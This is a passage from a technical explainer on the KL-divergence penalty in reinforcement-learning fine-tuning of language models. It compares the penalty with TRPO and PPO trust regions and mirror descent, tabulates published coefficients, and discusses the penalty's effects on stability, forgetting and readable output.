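*ARES* (2025), a method for models that reason about images and text, treats the KL budget as a "thinking budget" because limiting the divergence also limits how much the average reasoning length can change. The argument is correct, but the limit is loose. If the divergence is at most δ nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average of a quantity that ranges from 0 to M can change by at most M · √(δ/2). At δ = 2 this limit equals M, which the change could never exceed anyway.

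A KL budget also doesn't guarantee that the policy gets the most reward possible within it. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with their automatic sentiment score. They drew many continuations from the reference and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the maximum reward at each KL. After 2 million training samples, their policies were still well short of this maximum, but longer training closed most of the gap. They couldn't estimate the maximum at large divergences because that would have taken too many samples.

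### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore fixed a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

1. Choose a target, KL_target, for the divergence over a whole response, and a starting value of β.
2. At step t, measure the policy's current divergence from the reference, KL_t (here the KL of whole responses, not of one token).
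3. Compute the relative error, (KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, and limit it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Call the result e_t.
4. Set the next coefficient to β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t), and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the measured KL is 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. The cap limits each change in β to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. That is slow enough to smooth out noisy measurements but fast compared with the run, which had about 1,950 batches in the style tasks.

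The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text, on continuations of 24 tokens. Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.4 nats per token, or 40 times the per-token drift in the 5,000-token example. For summarization, the team went back to a fixed β.

The controller pushes the KL toward the target from above and below, whereas a constraint only sets an upper limit. When the KL is below the target, the controller lowers β, which encourages the policy to drift further whether or not that is useful. In the two-answer example, no useful policy is more than 2.3 nats from the reference, so with a target of 10 nats β would keep shrinking toward zero.

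AlpacaFarm uses a fixed coefficient rather than an adaptive one, as do most recent recipes. ARES, however, updates its multiplier from a moving average of the measured KL. In 2025, the open-source training libraries verl and OpenRLHF still offered an adaptive controller as an option, with a fixed coefficient as the default. Shah and colleagues report that Prime-RL, another library, seems to have removed its KL loss term entirely.

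### Published coefficients

Most recent recipes follow GRPO and put the KL term in the loss, but their coefficients β differ by a factor of several hundred. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) uses β = 0.0001 on mathematics problems. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same value for questions about videos of rooms. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) uses 0.001, as does *Euston* (2026), a project that trains a model not to go along with false mathematical statements. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) compares runs at 0.04, DeepSeekMath's value, with runs at 0.

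| Recipe | β | Estimator and placement | Length and normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit | K1 in the reward | Sum over up to 75 tokens |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Best at about 0.01 to 0.02 | K1 in the reward | Sum over the response |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | K3 in the loss | Average over each response, up to 1,024 tokens |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.0001 | K3 in the loss | Formula has one term for the whole response |
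| *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* | 0.0001 | In the loss | Up to 2,500 tokens for the smallest model |
| *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* | 0 and 0.04 | In the loss | Up to 4,096 tokens |
| *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* | 0.001 | Low-variance estimator in the loss | Up to 4,096 tokens |
| *Euston* | 0.001 | In the loss | Up to 16,384 tokens |
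| Shah and colleagues, samples from the current policy | 0.05 to 1 | K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss | Whole objective divided by the tokens in the batch, up to 1,024 per response |
| Shah and colleagues, samples from older policies | 0.005 | The same four combinations | Up to 4,096 tokens per response |

Other recipes set β to zero. DeepTool does so although its formula includes a KL term. *F-GRPO* (2026) also drops the term by default, but it tested β at 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.001 worked better of the two. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no single strength because the best value differs by domain, and it is low or zero for mathematics.

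A smaller coefficient can give a stronger penalty, because KL adds up over the tokens of a response. Ziegler and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.1, and Shah and colleagues' smallest value for current-policy samples is 0.05. Both teams put K1 in the reward. If the policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token, Ziegler and colleagues' longest summaries have a KL of 0.75 nats and a penalty of 0.075, on a reward with a standard deviation of 1. With the same drift, a 1,024-token solution in Shah and colleagues' experiments has a KL of 10.2 nats and a penalty of 0.51, when a correct answer earns 1.

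Coefficients are even harder to compare when one penalty is in the loss and the other is in the reward. DeepSeekMath's 0.04 is close to 0.05, but no single factor converts between the two placements. DeepSeekMath's penalty ignores the divergence that each token leads to, its method divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, and K3 in the loss has a different gradient from K1 in the reward.

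The penalty's effect also depends on the amount of training, since the penalty stays small until the policy has moved away from the reference. The larger models in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* trained for only 40 steps, against 1,000 in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. The Euston team calls its β of 0.001 low and says it gives the policy "substantial freedom", which is plausible for a KL term in the loss. If the same coefficient were applied to K1 in the reward, a response of 16,384 tokens that drifted by 0.01 nats per token would lose 0.16, which is not negligible beside a reward of 1.

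## How the penalty differs from trust regions in classical reinforcement learning

Like PPO's clipping, the KL terms in many classical reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far the policy moves from π_old, the version that produced the current batch of samples. Their formulas are almost the same as the KL penalty's, and papers often use β for both coefficients. But these terms only restrict the size of each update, so the policy can still move arbitrarily far over many updates. The KL penalty measures distance from a fixed π_ref, so it changes which policy training ends with.

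### TRPO and the bound behind it

Trust regions address a problem with reusing data. Suppose an agent has collected samples with π_old and has to judge, before collecting more, how well a changed policy π would do. In each state s it picks an action a. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced TRPO, estimate the gain with a surrogate objective:

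L(π) = E[ (π(a|s)/π_old(a|s)) · A(s, a) ], where s and a come from π_old.

A(s, a) is the advantage of the action under π_old. If π takes an action 1.5 times as often as π_old did, each sample of that action counts 1.5 times. This ratio corrects for the change in which actions are taken, but not for the resulting change in which states are visited, so the surrogate is accurate for small changes to the policy and may be badly wrong for large ones.

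Schulman and colleagues put a limit on that error. Let R(π) be the expected total reward when a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, and let A_max be the largest advantage in absolute value. Then

R(π) ≥ R(π_old) + L(π)/(1 − γ) − C · max_s KL(π_old(·|s)‖π(·|s)), with C = 4 · A_max · γ/(1 − γ)².

When π equals π_old, the surrogate and the divergence are both zero, so the right-hand side equals R(π_old). A policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore can't do worse than π_old, and repeating the step never lowers the reward.

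The penalty coefficient C is so large that the policy can barely change in one update. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600. Suppose that in every state π_old chooses evenly between two actions with advantages of +1 and −1. The policy that maximizes the bound raises the good action's probability only from 0.5 to about 0.5013. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint, KL(π_old‖π) ≤ δ, averaged over states because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. With δ = 0.01 nats, the good action's probability can rise to about 0.57. The bound no longer strictly guarantees improvement, though the reward still tended to rise steadily in TRPO's experiments. For each update, TRPO rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities, takes a step, and shortens the step if the measured KL exceeds δ.

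TRPO's divergence is KL(π_old‖π), while the language-model penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), with the trained policy first. The order hardly matters for small steps. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.55 gives 0.00503 nats in TRPO's order and 0.00501 in the other. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) finds that penalizing steps in either order is approximately equivalent to the natural policy gradient, an older method. But a language model's policy may be tens of nats from its reference, and at that distance the order matters a great deal.

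### PPO's clipping and its KL variant

PPO was an attempt to get TRPO's stability with ordinary gradient steps. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write ρ for the ratio π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) and maximize

E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ],

where clip holds ρ within the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. For an action with an advantage of +1, the objective rises with ρ up to 1.2 and is flat beyond it. For an action with an advantage of −1, it is flat once ρ has fallen below 0.8. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If training has made a good action less likely, the unclipped term applies at any ratio, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

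Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* that a clipped sample contributes no gradient, but its ratio can still move further out because the other samples in the batch change the same network weights. For this reason, *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that clipping does not define a trust region in the formal sense, although the clipped objective does have theoretical guarantees of steady improvement.

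The 2017 PPO paper also tested a version with a KL term, which maximizes E[ρ · A − β · KL(π_old‖π)]. After each update, β halves if the measured KL is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles if it is above 1.5 times the target. The targets were between 0.003 and 0.03 nats per action for a single update. Ziegler and colleagues later used a similar controller for language models, but it regulated the distance from the reference model over the whole run, with a target of about 0.4 nats per token.

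Schulman and colleagues compared these objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping scored up to 0.82, the adaptive KL penalty up to 0.74 and a fixed KL penalty up to 0.72. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up far worse than random. Having some limit on the policy update therefore affected the average score much more than the choice of limit.

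PPO's clipping may itself be a form of KL penalty. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL term whose coefficient varies from sample to sample reproduces the clipped gradient exactly. The coefficient becomes nonzero at the edge of the clipping range, where the penalty has to cancel the reward part of the gradient. The two losses gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks.

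At the start of each batch, π equals π_old, every ratio is 1, and the gradient of the KL term is zero, so neither clipping nor a KL term limits the first gradient step. A method that takes only one step per batch is therefore a plain policy gradient. Tomar and colleagues found that single steps gave worse results for their KL-based method, and settled on ten. In contrast, the gradient of a penalty toward a fixed reference is zero only while the policy still matches the reference. After the first update, the penalty acts on every step, even if each batch is used only once.

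### Mirror descent and MPO

Mirror descent is a general optimization method that, at each step, improves a linear approximation of the objective while paying for distance from the current point. Applied to a policy, with KL as the distance, the update is

π_new = the policy that maximizes E[A(s, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_old), where a comes from π.

The step size η sets how far one update may go. This is the penalized objective again, with π_old in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so the same algebra gives its solution:

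π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(η · A(s, a)).

A neural network can't move directly to this distribution, so Tomar and colleagues approximate it with several gradient steps per batch. Their method had a higher average score than PPO on all six simulated bodies and than TRPO on five, though some of the margins over TRPO were within the error bars. On the sixth, a humanoid, TRPO scored 4,414 against 3,234. These results cast doubt on the idea that TRPO needs its hard constraint. They also seem to conflict with the 2017 result, in which KL penalties scored lower than clipping. Tomar and colleagues suggest the most likely reasons are that PPO's KL version used small subsets of the data for each gradient step and adjusted β on a different schedule.

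Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, arrive at nearly the same update by way of Bayesian inference. Their algorithm, MPO, repeats two steps:

1. Reweight the actions of the current policy by exp(Q(s, a)/T), where Q is the expected total reward after taking the action and T is a temperature. The advantage is Q minus the state's average, and that average drops out when the probabilities are normalized.
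2. Fit the network to the reweighted actions by supervised learning, with a second KL limit that stops it from overfitting the samples.

Instead of choosing T directly, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set a KL budget for each update and solve for the T that meets it.

Like MPO, Korbak and colleagues' interpretation of the KL penalty has a prior and a posterior, but the reference model stays the prior for the whole run. The reward therefore counts as evidence once, with weight 1/β. In MPO, each posterior approximately becomes the next prior, so the same evidence counts again at every iteration and its total weight grows without limit.

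### Where each anchor leads

In the earlier two-answer example, the reference gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1. Rewards are 1 and 0, and a response is a single choice, so the advantage is the reward minus a constant that drops out. With η = 1, each mirror-descent update multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e. After k updates from the reference,

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · η · r(y)),

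which is the tilted optimum for β = 1/(k · η). Four updates with η = 1 reach the policy that a fixed penalty of β = 0.25 would produce, and ten updates reach the one for β = 0.1. With exact updates, then, a step limit takes the policy through a series of tilted optima toward perfect accuracy, and stopping early amounts to choosing a β. The optimization literature has a name for the version that keeps the original anchor and adds up the rewards, "follow the regularized leader", and Tomar and colleagues cite its equivalence to mirror descent.

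With a fixed anchor and β = 1, accuracy stops at 0.23 however long training continues. Tang and Munos (2025) observed this in a small experiment in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, using a table of probabilities instead of a network. The policy started at the reference and followed a correct estimate of the penalized gradient. It moved toward the tilted optimum and got closer when each gradient used more samples.

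A single update can carry both anchors. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses one that, for a single-turn problem and in the notation used here, comes to

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(βη) · π_old(y)^(1 − βη) · exp(η · r(y)).

The new policy is a weighted blend of the reference and the previous policy, tilted toward reward. If training converges, π_new equals π_old, and solving the equation gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), up to normalization. This solution depends on β but not on the step size η, which controls how fast the policy changes during training.

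| Updates, with η = 1 | Accuracy with a step limit only | Accuracy with a step limit and a reference penalty of β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.86 |

Tomar and colleagues cite results showing that, after K iterations, mirror descent on the plain reward is within an error of order 1/√K of the best possible policy. With an added entropy term, the error shrinks faster, at roughly 1/K, but the method converges to the optimum of the modified problem, which they call "a biased solution". For a robot controller, the bias is a drawback accepted for faster convergence. Developers who use the KL penalty on a language model often want the bias, because they don't trust the reward enough to maximize it.

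Limiting the size of each update also does little to preserve what the model started with. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so twenty updates of 0.01 nats each in the same direction put the policy about 4 nats from where it began, not 0.2.

A fixed anchor can be a poor choice even when only reward matters. Getting within a small ε of the best reward requires β of order ε, and a penalty that weak may not help during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with a single prompt where the base model gives a best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training, even with exact gradients, first makes that response exponentially unlikely, while the average reward keeps rising because good but suboptimal responses become more likely. Training then stalls for exponentially many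 steps. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this at any strength that permits a near-optimal result, because it pulls the policy back appreciably only after the probability has collapsed. If the anchor moves, each stage can use a strong penalty and the policy can still reach the best reward. Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in real training, but their problem is a worst case built for a proof, and the theorem doesn't establish how common the effect is.

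Measuring distance from a reference thus gives a step limit if developers replace the reference at every update, and the KL penalty if they never replace it.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

In robotics and games there is often no pretrained model worth staying close to. Training in these areas commonly adds only an entropy bonus to the objective, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

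The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC). Tomar and colleagues show that replacing π_old with the uniform policy in their objective gives SAC's loss, and they describe SAC as a trust-region method around the uniform policy. That name is misleading under the distinction drawn here, because the uniform policy never moves and nothing in SAC's policy update keeps consecutive policies close. SAC uses a fixed-reference penalty whose reference weights all actions equally. Such a reference makes sense for a robot arm, where exploration is useful, but much less for text.

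### Why language-model recipes carry both

PPO and GRPO, as developers use them on language models, can include both clipping and a KL penalty, which serve different purposes. Generating long responses takes a lot of compute, so developers take several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. The ratio π/π_old corrects for that, but a few very large ratios can let a handful of tokens dominate the update. Huang and colleagues conclude from their analysis of a simplified PPO that clipping helps mainly by limiting this statistical problem and doesn't directly improve the optimization. The reference penalty would still have a purpose if developers generated a fresh batch for every step. Setting β to zero, as many reasoning recipes do, removes the penalty but leaves clipping in place.

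### Masking in DeepSeek-V3.2

Per-token clipping only loosely limits how much an update can change the probability of a long response. If an update lowers the probability of every token in a 1,000-token response by 10%, each ratio is 0.9, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping has no effect. But the log-probability of the whole response falls by 105 nats, so the policy will practically never write it again.

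*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a check on the whole response. Training drops the reward term for a response of T tokens if its advantage is negative and

(1/T) · Σ_t log[ π_old(y_t|x, y_<t)/π(y_t|x, y_<t) ] > δ.

The left-hand side is a single-sample estimate of KL(π_old‖π) per token, the same divergence that TRPO constrains, in the same direction. In the example it is 0.105, so any threshold below that would remove the response if it had scored worse than its group's average. TRPO shortens the whole update when the divergence is too large, whereas this rule discards individual responses and does not limit how far the rest of the batch moves the policy.

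The rule doesn't apply to responses with positive advantages. The DeepSeek team reasons that a model gains most from learning from its own mistakes, but that a bad response the current policy would hardly write any more is no longer its own mistake, and pushing its probability down further may destabilize training. This makes some sense, because a good response's probability can't rise above 1, while training can keep pushing a bad response down indefinitely and gives little indication of where the probability should go instead.

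The mask also catches errors that training steps didn't cause. Developers generate responses with software built for speed, which may compute slightly different probabilities from the training software for the same weights. DeepSeek takes π_old directly from the generating software, so the measured divergence includes this mismatch. The team observed that masking improved stability in some otherwise unstable training runs. The mask doesn't apply to the penalty, so a masked response still pulls the policy toward the reference when β is above zero.

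### The anchor in the Kimi models

Lambert observes that recent Kimi models train without a KL penalty or a reference model. Huang and colleagues classify the published method as an implicit form of mirror descent, anchored to the most recent policy, so on their reading it still uses a form of KL regularization.

Taking logarithms of the mirror-descent update shows how. For every response, the new policy should satisfy

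log[π_new(y)/π_old(y)] = η · (r(y) − b),

where b is a baseline that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Instead of maximizing reward minus a penalty, one can train the policy with a squared loss that pushes the left-hand side toward the right. No KL term appears, but a response whose reward equals the baseline has a target log-ratio of zero, so the loss holds its probability where it was. In the version that Huang and colleagues call KimiPO, b is the average reward, which is an approximation. In the two-answer example with η = 1, the average is 0.10 and the exact baseline is 0.16. They prove that both choices of baseline preserve the base model's chance of finding the best responses, under the simplifying assumption that only the last layer of the network is trained.

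On this account, the Kimi models are trained with a limit on the size of each policy update but no fixed reference. Lambert's description and Kimi's are compatible, because such a method does not pull the policy back toward the model from which reinforcement learning began.

### Can a step limit do the penalty's job?

A step limit that slows the policy's drift may also reduce the damage from an imperfect reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found some evidence of this when they trained language models against a learned reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgment. They treat PPO's objective as an implicit penalty on KL(π_old‖π), and note that in a well-tuned implementation it makes KL(π‖π_ref) grow much more slowly. This implicit penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did.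 They didn't know why, and warned that their results on the explicit penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

The exact theory doesn't explain it either. In the two-answer example, a step limit and a fixed penalty take the policy through the same tilted distributions, so at the same distance from the reference they should exploit a flawed reward equally. Any real difference would have to come from departures from exact updates, such as small batches, token-by-token clipping, and a network that can't change one response's probability without affecting others.

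## Effects on stability, retained abilities and readable output

Small batches make every update noisy. Limiting the size of each update makes the random changes smaller but doesn't undo them, whereas the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

### How the penalty steadies training

Suppose a model can begin a line of its solution with "so" or "thus", and the choice doesn't affect the answer. The policy gradient still credits every token in a response with that response's reward. If the few sampled solutions with "thus" happen to be correct more often, "thus" becomes more likely. These chance updates average to zero, but the probability still drifts because the expected reward is the same at any value.

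Let p be the probability of "thus" and z its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and let the reference give both words 0.5, so that its log-odds are 0. The gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) with respect to z is p(1 − p) · z, so the penalty pushes z back toward 0 with a force of

β · p(1 − p) · z.

Near the reference model, the KL penalty pulls the policy back with a strength roughly proportional to how far it has moved. Suppose a model chooses between two outputs, z is the log-odds of the first, and the reference model has z = 0. If noise moves z up or down by 0.1 at random at every step, the typical displacement after 1,000 steps is about 3.2, which puts the probability of the first output near 0.96 or 0.04. If the penalty also removes 1% of the displacement at each step, the typical displacement levels off at about 0.7, and the probability stays around 0.67 or 0.33.

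The KL penalty is much better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one, because its pull toward the reference model weakens when the policy has moved far away. When the reference model gives two options equal probability and the policy gives one of them probability p, the penalty's gradient on the logit peaks at about 0.22β, where β is the penalty coefficient. This peak occurs at p = 0.82, and the gradient falls to 0.05β at p = 0.99 and 0.007β at p = 0.999.

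*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) provides an early measurement of the stabilizing effect. OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft by imitating online videos, then improved it through reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty toward the pretrained agent, training worked at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Without the penalty, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs at that rate, and the best of the five rates tried was 3 × 10⁻⁶, about seven times lower. The team suspects that the penalty prevents overly large updates, especially early on, when the value function is still untrained. Each result comes from a single run.

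Developers have other defenses against early damage. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network so that its poor early updates couldn't partly destroy the pretrained policy. Some runs are stable without a KL penalty. Lambert shows a 7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO on verifiable rewards with β = 0. Its reward climbs over about a million episodes while the KL from the reference rises and then fluctuates, a pattern he calls healthy.

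### Abilities that the reward does not test

The Minecraft agent also appeared to forget a skill from pretraining. It had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires wood, a series of tools, smelted iron and diamonds, and it received a reward for each item along the way. Its pretraining data showed players smelting iron, though the agent never completed the whole sequence itself. Such a skill brings no reward until the agent has mastered the earlier steps, and training on those steps may erase the skill first.

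To prevent this, the team added a forward KL term, KL(π_ref‖π), where π_ref is the pretrained policy. Its coefficient started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after every iteration, halving about every 1,400 iterations. A high fixed coefficient had kept the agent from pursuing the reward, and a low one had not preserved its skills. The decaying coefficient protects the skills early in training and eventually lets the policy maximize the reward freely.

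With the KL term, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 of roughly 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only early items such as logs, planks and crafting tables. The team attributes the stall to forgetting, which is likely but not certain. The KL term had replaced the usual entropy bonus, so the run without it had nothing to encourage exploration. Some of the KL term's benefit may therefore have come from humanlike exploration.

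Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, tested the forgetting explanation more directly by measuring old skills during fine-tuning. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to complete four stages in order, and the pretrained policy could already do the last two. While plain fine-tuning trained the policy on the first stages, the success rate on the final stage fell to zero within 100,000 steps, and the arm learned no faster than one trained from scratch. With a KL term computed on stored states from pretraining, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time.

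The results depended heavily on which states were used to compute the divergence. In the dungeon game NetHack, the best method used the states that the policy was currently visiting. It raised the score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000, while plain fine-tuning made the agent worse. The same method failed completely on the robot tasks and the video game Montezuma's Revenge, because the pretrained policy had never learned the opening stages and the penalty forced the agent to copy useless behavior there. Even in NetHack, the method struggled to preserve the agent's ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle found only deep in the dungeon. The version that computed the divergence on stored states kept rehearsing that skill.

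The usual KL penalty for language models resembles the method that worked best in NetHack, because it measures divergence on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. During a run on mathematics, it doesn't measure changes in translation and can protect that ability only indirectly, through the weights that both abilities share. This is consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that translation and reading comprehension got worse despite their KL penalty.

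The Minecraft and NetHack results are only partly comparable to language-model fine-tuning because both experiments used forward KL, while the standard language-model penalty uses reverse KL. Reverse KL penalizes dropped behavior only lightly. If the reference takes a useful action 1% of the time, a policy that abandons it entirely adds only 0.01 nats of reverse KL. The standard penalty therefore does little to preserve rarely used skills. Wołczyk and colleagues also studied only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

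Evidence from language models suggests that distance from the starting model is a useful indicator of how much a model forgets in fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either supervised examples or GRPO. They tried dozens of hyperparameter settings and tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, factual knowledge and coding. The GRPO models improved on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while the supervised models lost old abilities in reaching the same performance, most sharply in mathematics. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

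They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was KL(π_ref‖π) averaged over prompts from the new task, with the original model as the reference. A quadratic curve in this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The 96% that Lambert quotes comes from a toy problem, in which a small network that could already classify digits and clothing learned to tell even digits from odd ones. There, the reverse KL used in the standard penalty did nearly as well, at 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 58%.

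In the toy problem, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies were perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the accurate policy closest to the original network and used it to generate labels for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In a separate test on chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. They conclude that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from the model's own samples, which are already reasonably probable under the original model.

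They prove that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the accurate policy closest to the starting point in KL(π‖π_ref), which is the filtered model that Dymetman describes. In the earlier calculation, however, A, the common correct answer, went from 9 times to about 240 times as likely as B, the rare one. The results differ because the theorem idealizes training as a series of exact projections, and ordinary gradient steps on a table of probabilities don't behave that way. Training can still end close to the minimum KL while losing a rare correct answer, since the filtered model is 2.30 nats from the reference and a policy that always answers A is 2.41 nats away.

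These results don't show how much a KL penalty helps a language model keep its abilities, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not vary β. Their models kept their abilities without a penalty, while the models Ouyang and colleagues trained with a penalty still lost some. The two studies used different tasks and rewards, so both results can be true. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that the relationship is untested at the scale of the largest models and for off-policy training. The penalty probably helps retention most when something else pushes the policy far from the reference model, such as a long run or a reward that favors unusual text.

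### Fluent text

Language drift is the gradual departure of a model's text from ordinary language when the reward doesn't measure fluency. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues got strings of adverbs and exclamation marks when they trained without a penalty. With the penalty, the amount of drift varies. In tests on a smaller GPT-2 model with the automatic sentiment score, policies that moved further from the reference got higher rewards but produced samples that the team describes as less natural.

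The penalty discourages text that the reference model would rarely produce, because the log-ratio grows without limit as the reference's probability approaches zero. Suppose the policy raises a token's probability to 0.5. If the reference gave that token a probability of 0.2, the log-ratio is 0.9 nats, and at β = 0.1 the penalty in the reward is 0.09. If the reference gave it one in a million, the log-ratio is 13.1 nats and the penalty is 1.3. Only a large gain in reward from a checker or reward model would offset that.

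For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues further increased the penalty on unlikely tokens by dividing the reference model's logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities, by a temperature of 0.7. This raised every probability ratio to the power 1/0.7, so a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the best alternative became about 19,000 times less likely.

The reference model assigns each token a probability based on the text before it. A first needless exclamation mark may be very unlikely, while the tenth in a row is fairly predictable, so a model can incur a large penalty for starting a bad pattern and only small ones for continuing it. Human preference scores don't necessarily reveal such damage either. Labelers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% to 88% of the time, but Ziegler and colleagues had asked them to judge only style.

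Stiennon and colleagues measured readability more directly. Labelers rated summaries for coherence, along with coverage, accuracy and overall quality, and the penalized policy beat the supervised model on all four. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't have to reduce fluency, although the labelers did not rate an unpenalized policy this way.

In one overoptimization experiment on summarization, a policy reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the supervised model. For a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum length in that task, this is 5.2 nats per token, which means each token was, in the geometric average, about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. Text that improbable under the supervised model would probably not read normally.

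Once text is fluent, however, higher probability under the reference model is little help in judging which version is better. When labelers compared two summaries from the policies trained on human feedback, the supervised model's log-probability agreed with their choice no more than 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. There is fairly strong evidence that the KL penalty guards against gibberish, but only weak evidence that it measures quality within readable text.

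### Readable chains of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, its intermediate working, before its final answer. People who want to follow that working worry that it will switch between languages (language mixing) or become too compressed or idiosyncratic to understand. A checker that compares only final answers does nothing to prevent either problem.

The experiments on forgetting don't settle whether a KL penalty keeps output readable. Shenfeld and colleagues scored models on benchmarks, and a model could keep its scores while its written reasoning became unreadable. The mathematics of the objective gives some guidance, but conclusions drawn from it are inferred rather than measured.

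Suppose the reference mixes languages in 1% of its solutions, and that these solutions are correct 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. If the policy reaches the exact optimum, the penalty almost completely prevents mixing from spreading. The optimum raises the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so the odds of mixing can rise by a factor of at most 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, however small β is.

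Changing the language of its solutions may be easier for a real model than changing which ones are correct. In the extreme case, the model can adjust only how often it mixes languages, so mixed-language and single-language solutions each keep their original accuracy. The expected reward is then 0.1 higher for mixing than for not mixing, and the odds of mixing grow by a factor of exp(0.1/β).

| β | Share of mixed solutions at the exact optimum | Share if the policy can change only how often it mixes |
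|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 99.6% |

The coefficients here apply to a sequence-level penalty in the reward. At the small values common in reasoning recipes, a modest gain in accuracy could therefore be enough to make mixing normal despite the penalty. The penalty for a single odd token is also small. At β = 0.001, the one-in-a-million token from the previous example reduces the reward by 0.013, while a correct answer earns 1.

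If language mixing has no effect on accuracy, the optimum leaves it at the reference's 1% for any positive β, and the penalty's main role is to stop random drift. Even a weak penalty might help in this case, given enough training steps. If the reference mixes languages in a third of its solutions, however, the penalty discourages changes to that rate too, so it can't remove the mixing.

How well the KL penalty keeps output readable depends largely on how the reference model writes. A reference fine-tuned on clear solutions in one language gives foreign words and private shorthand a lower probability than a model only pretrained on text of every kind, so the same β penalizes them more. Developers can also reward readability directly, for example by scoring the share of words in the prompt's language. This is more precise than a KL penalty, which opposes every departure from the reference,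 including better ways of reasoning. But the model can learn to raise the score without writing more readably.

### What the pull costs

The KL penalty counteracts random drift, but it also resists improvement. In the Minecraft experiments, a coefficient that was too high prevented the agent from optimizing the reward properly. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention methods can be harmful when the pretrained policy is poor, because they keep the new policy from improving on it. How much a penalty slows learning therefore depends on how often the reference is wrong and whether its errors occur at points that decide the outcome.

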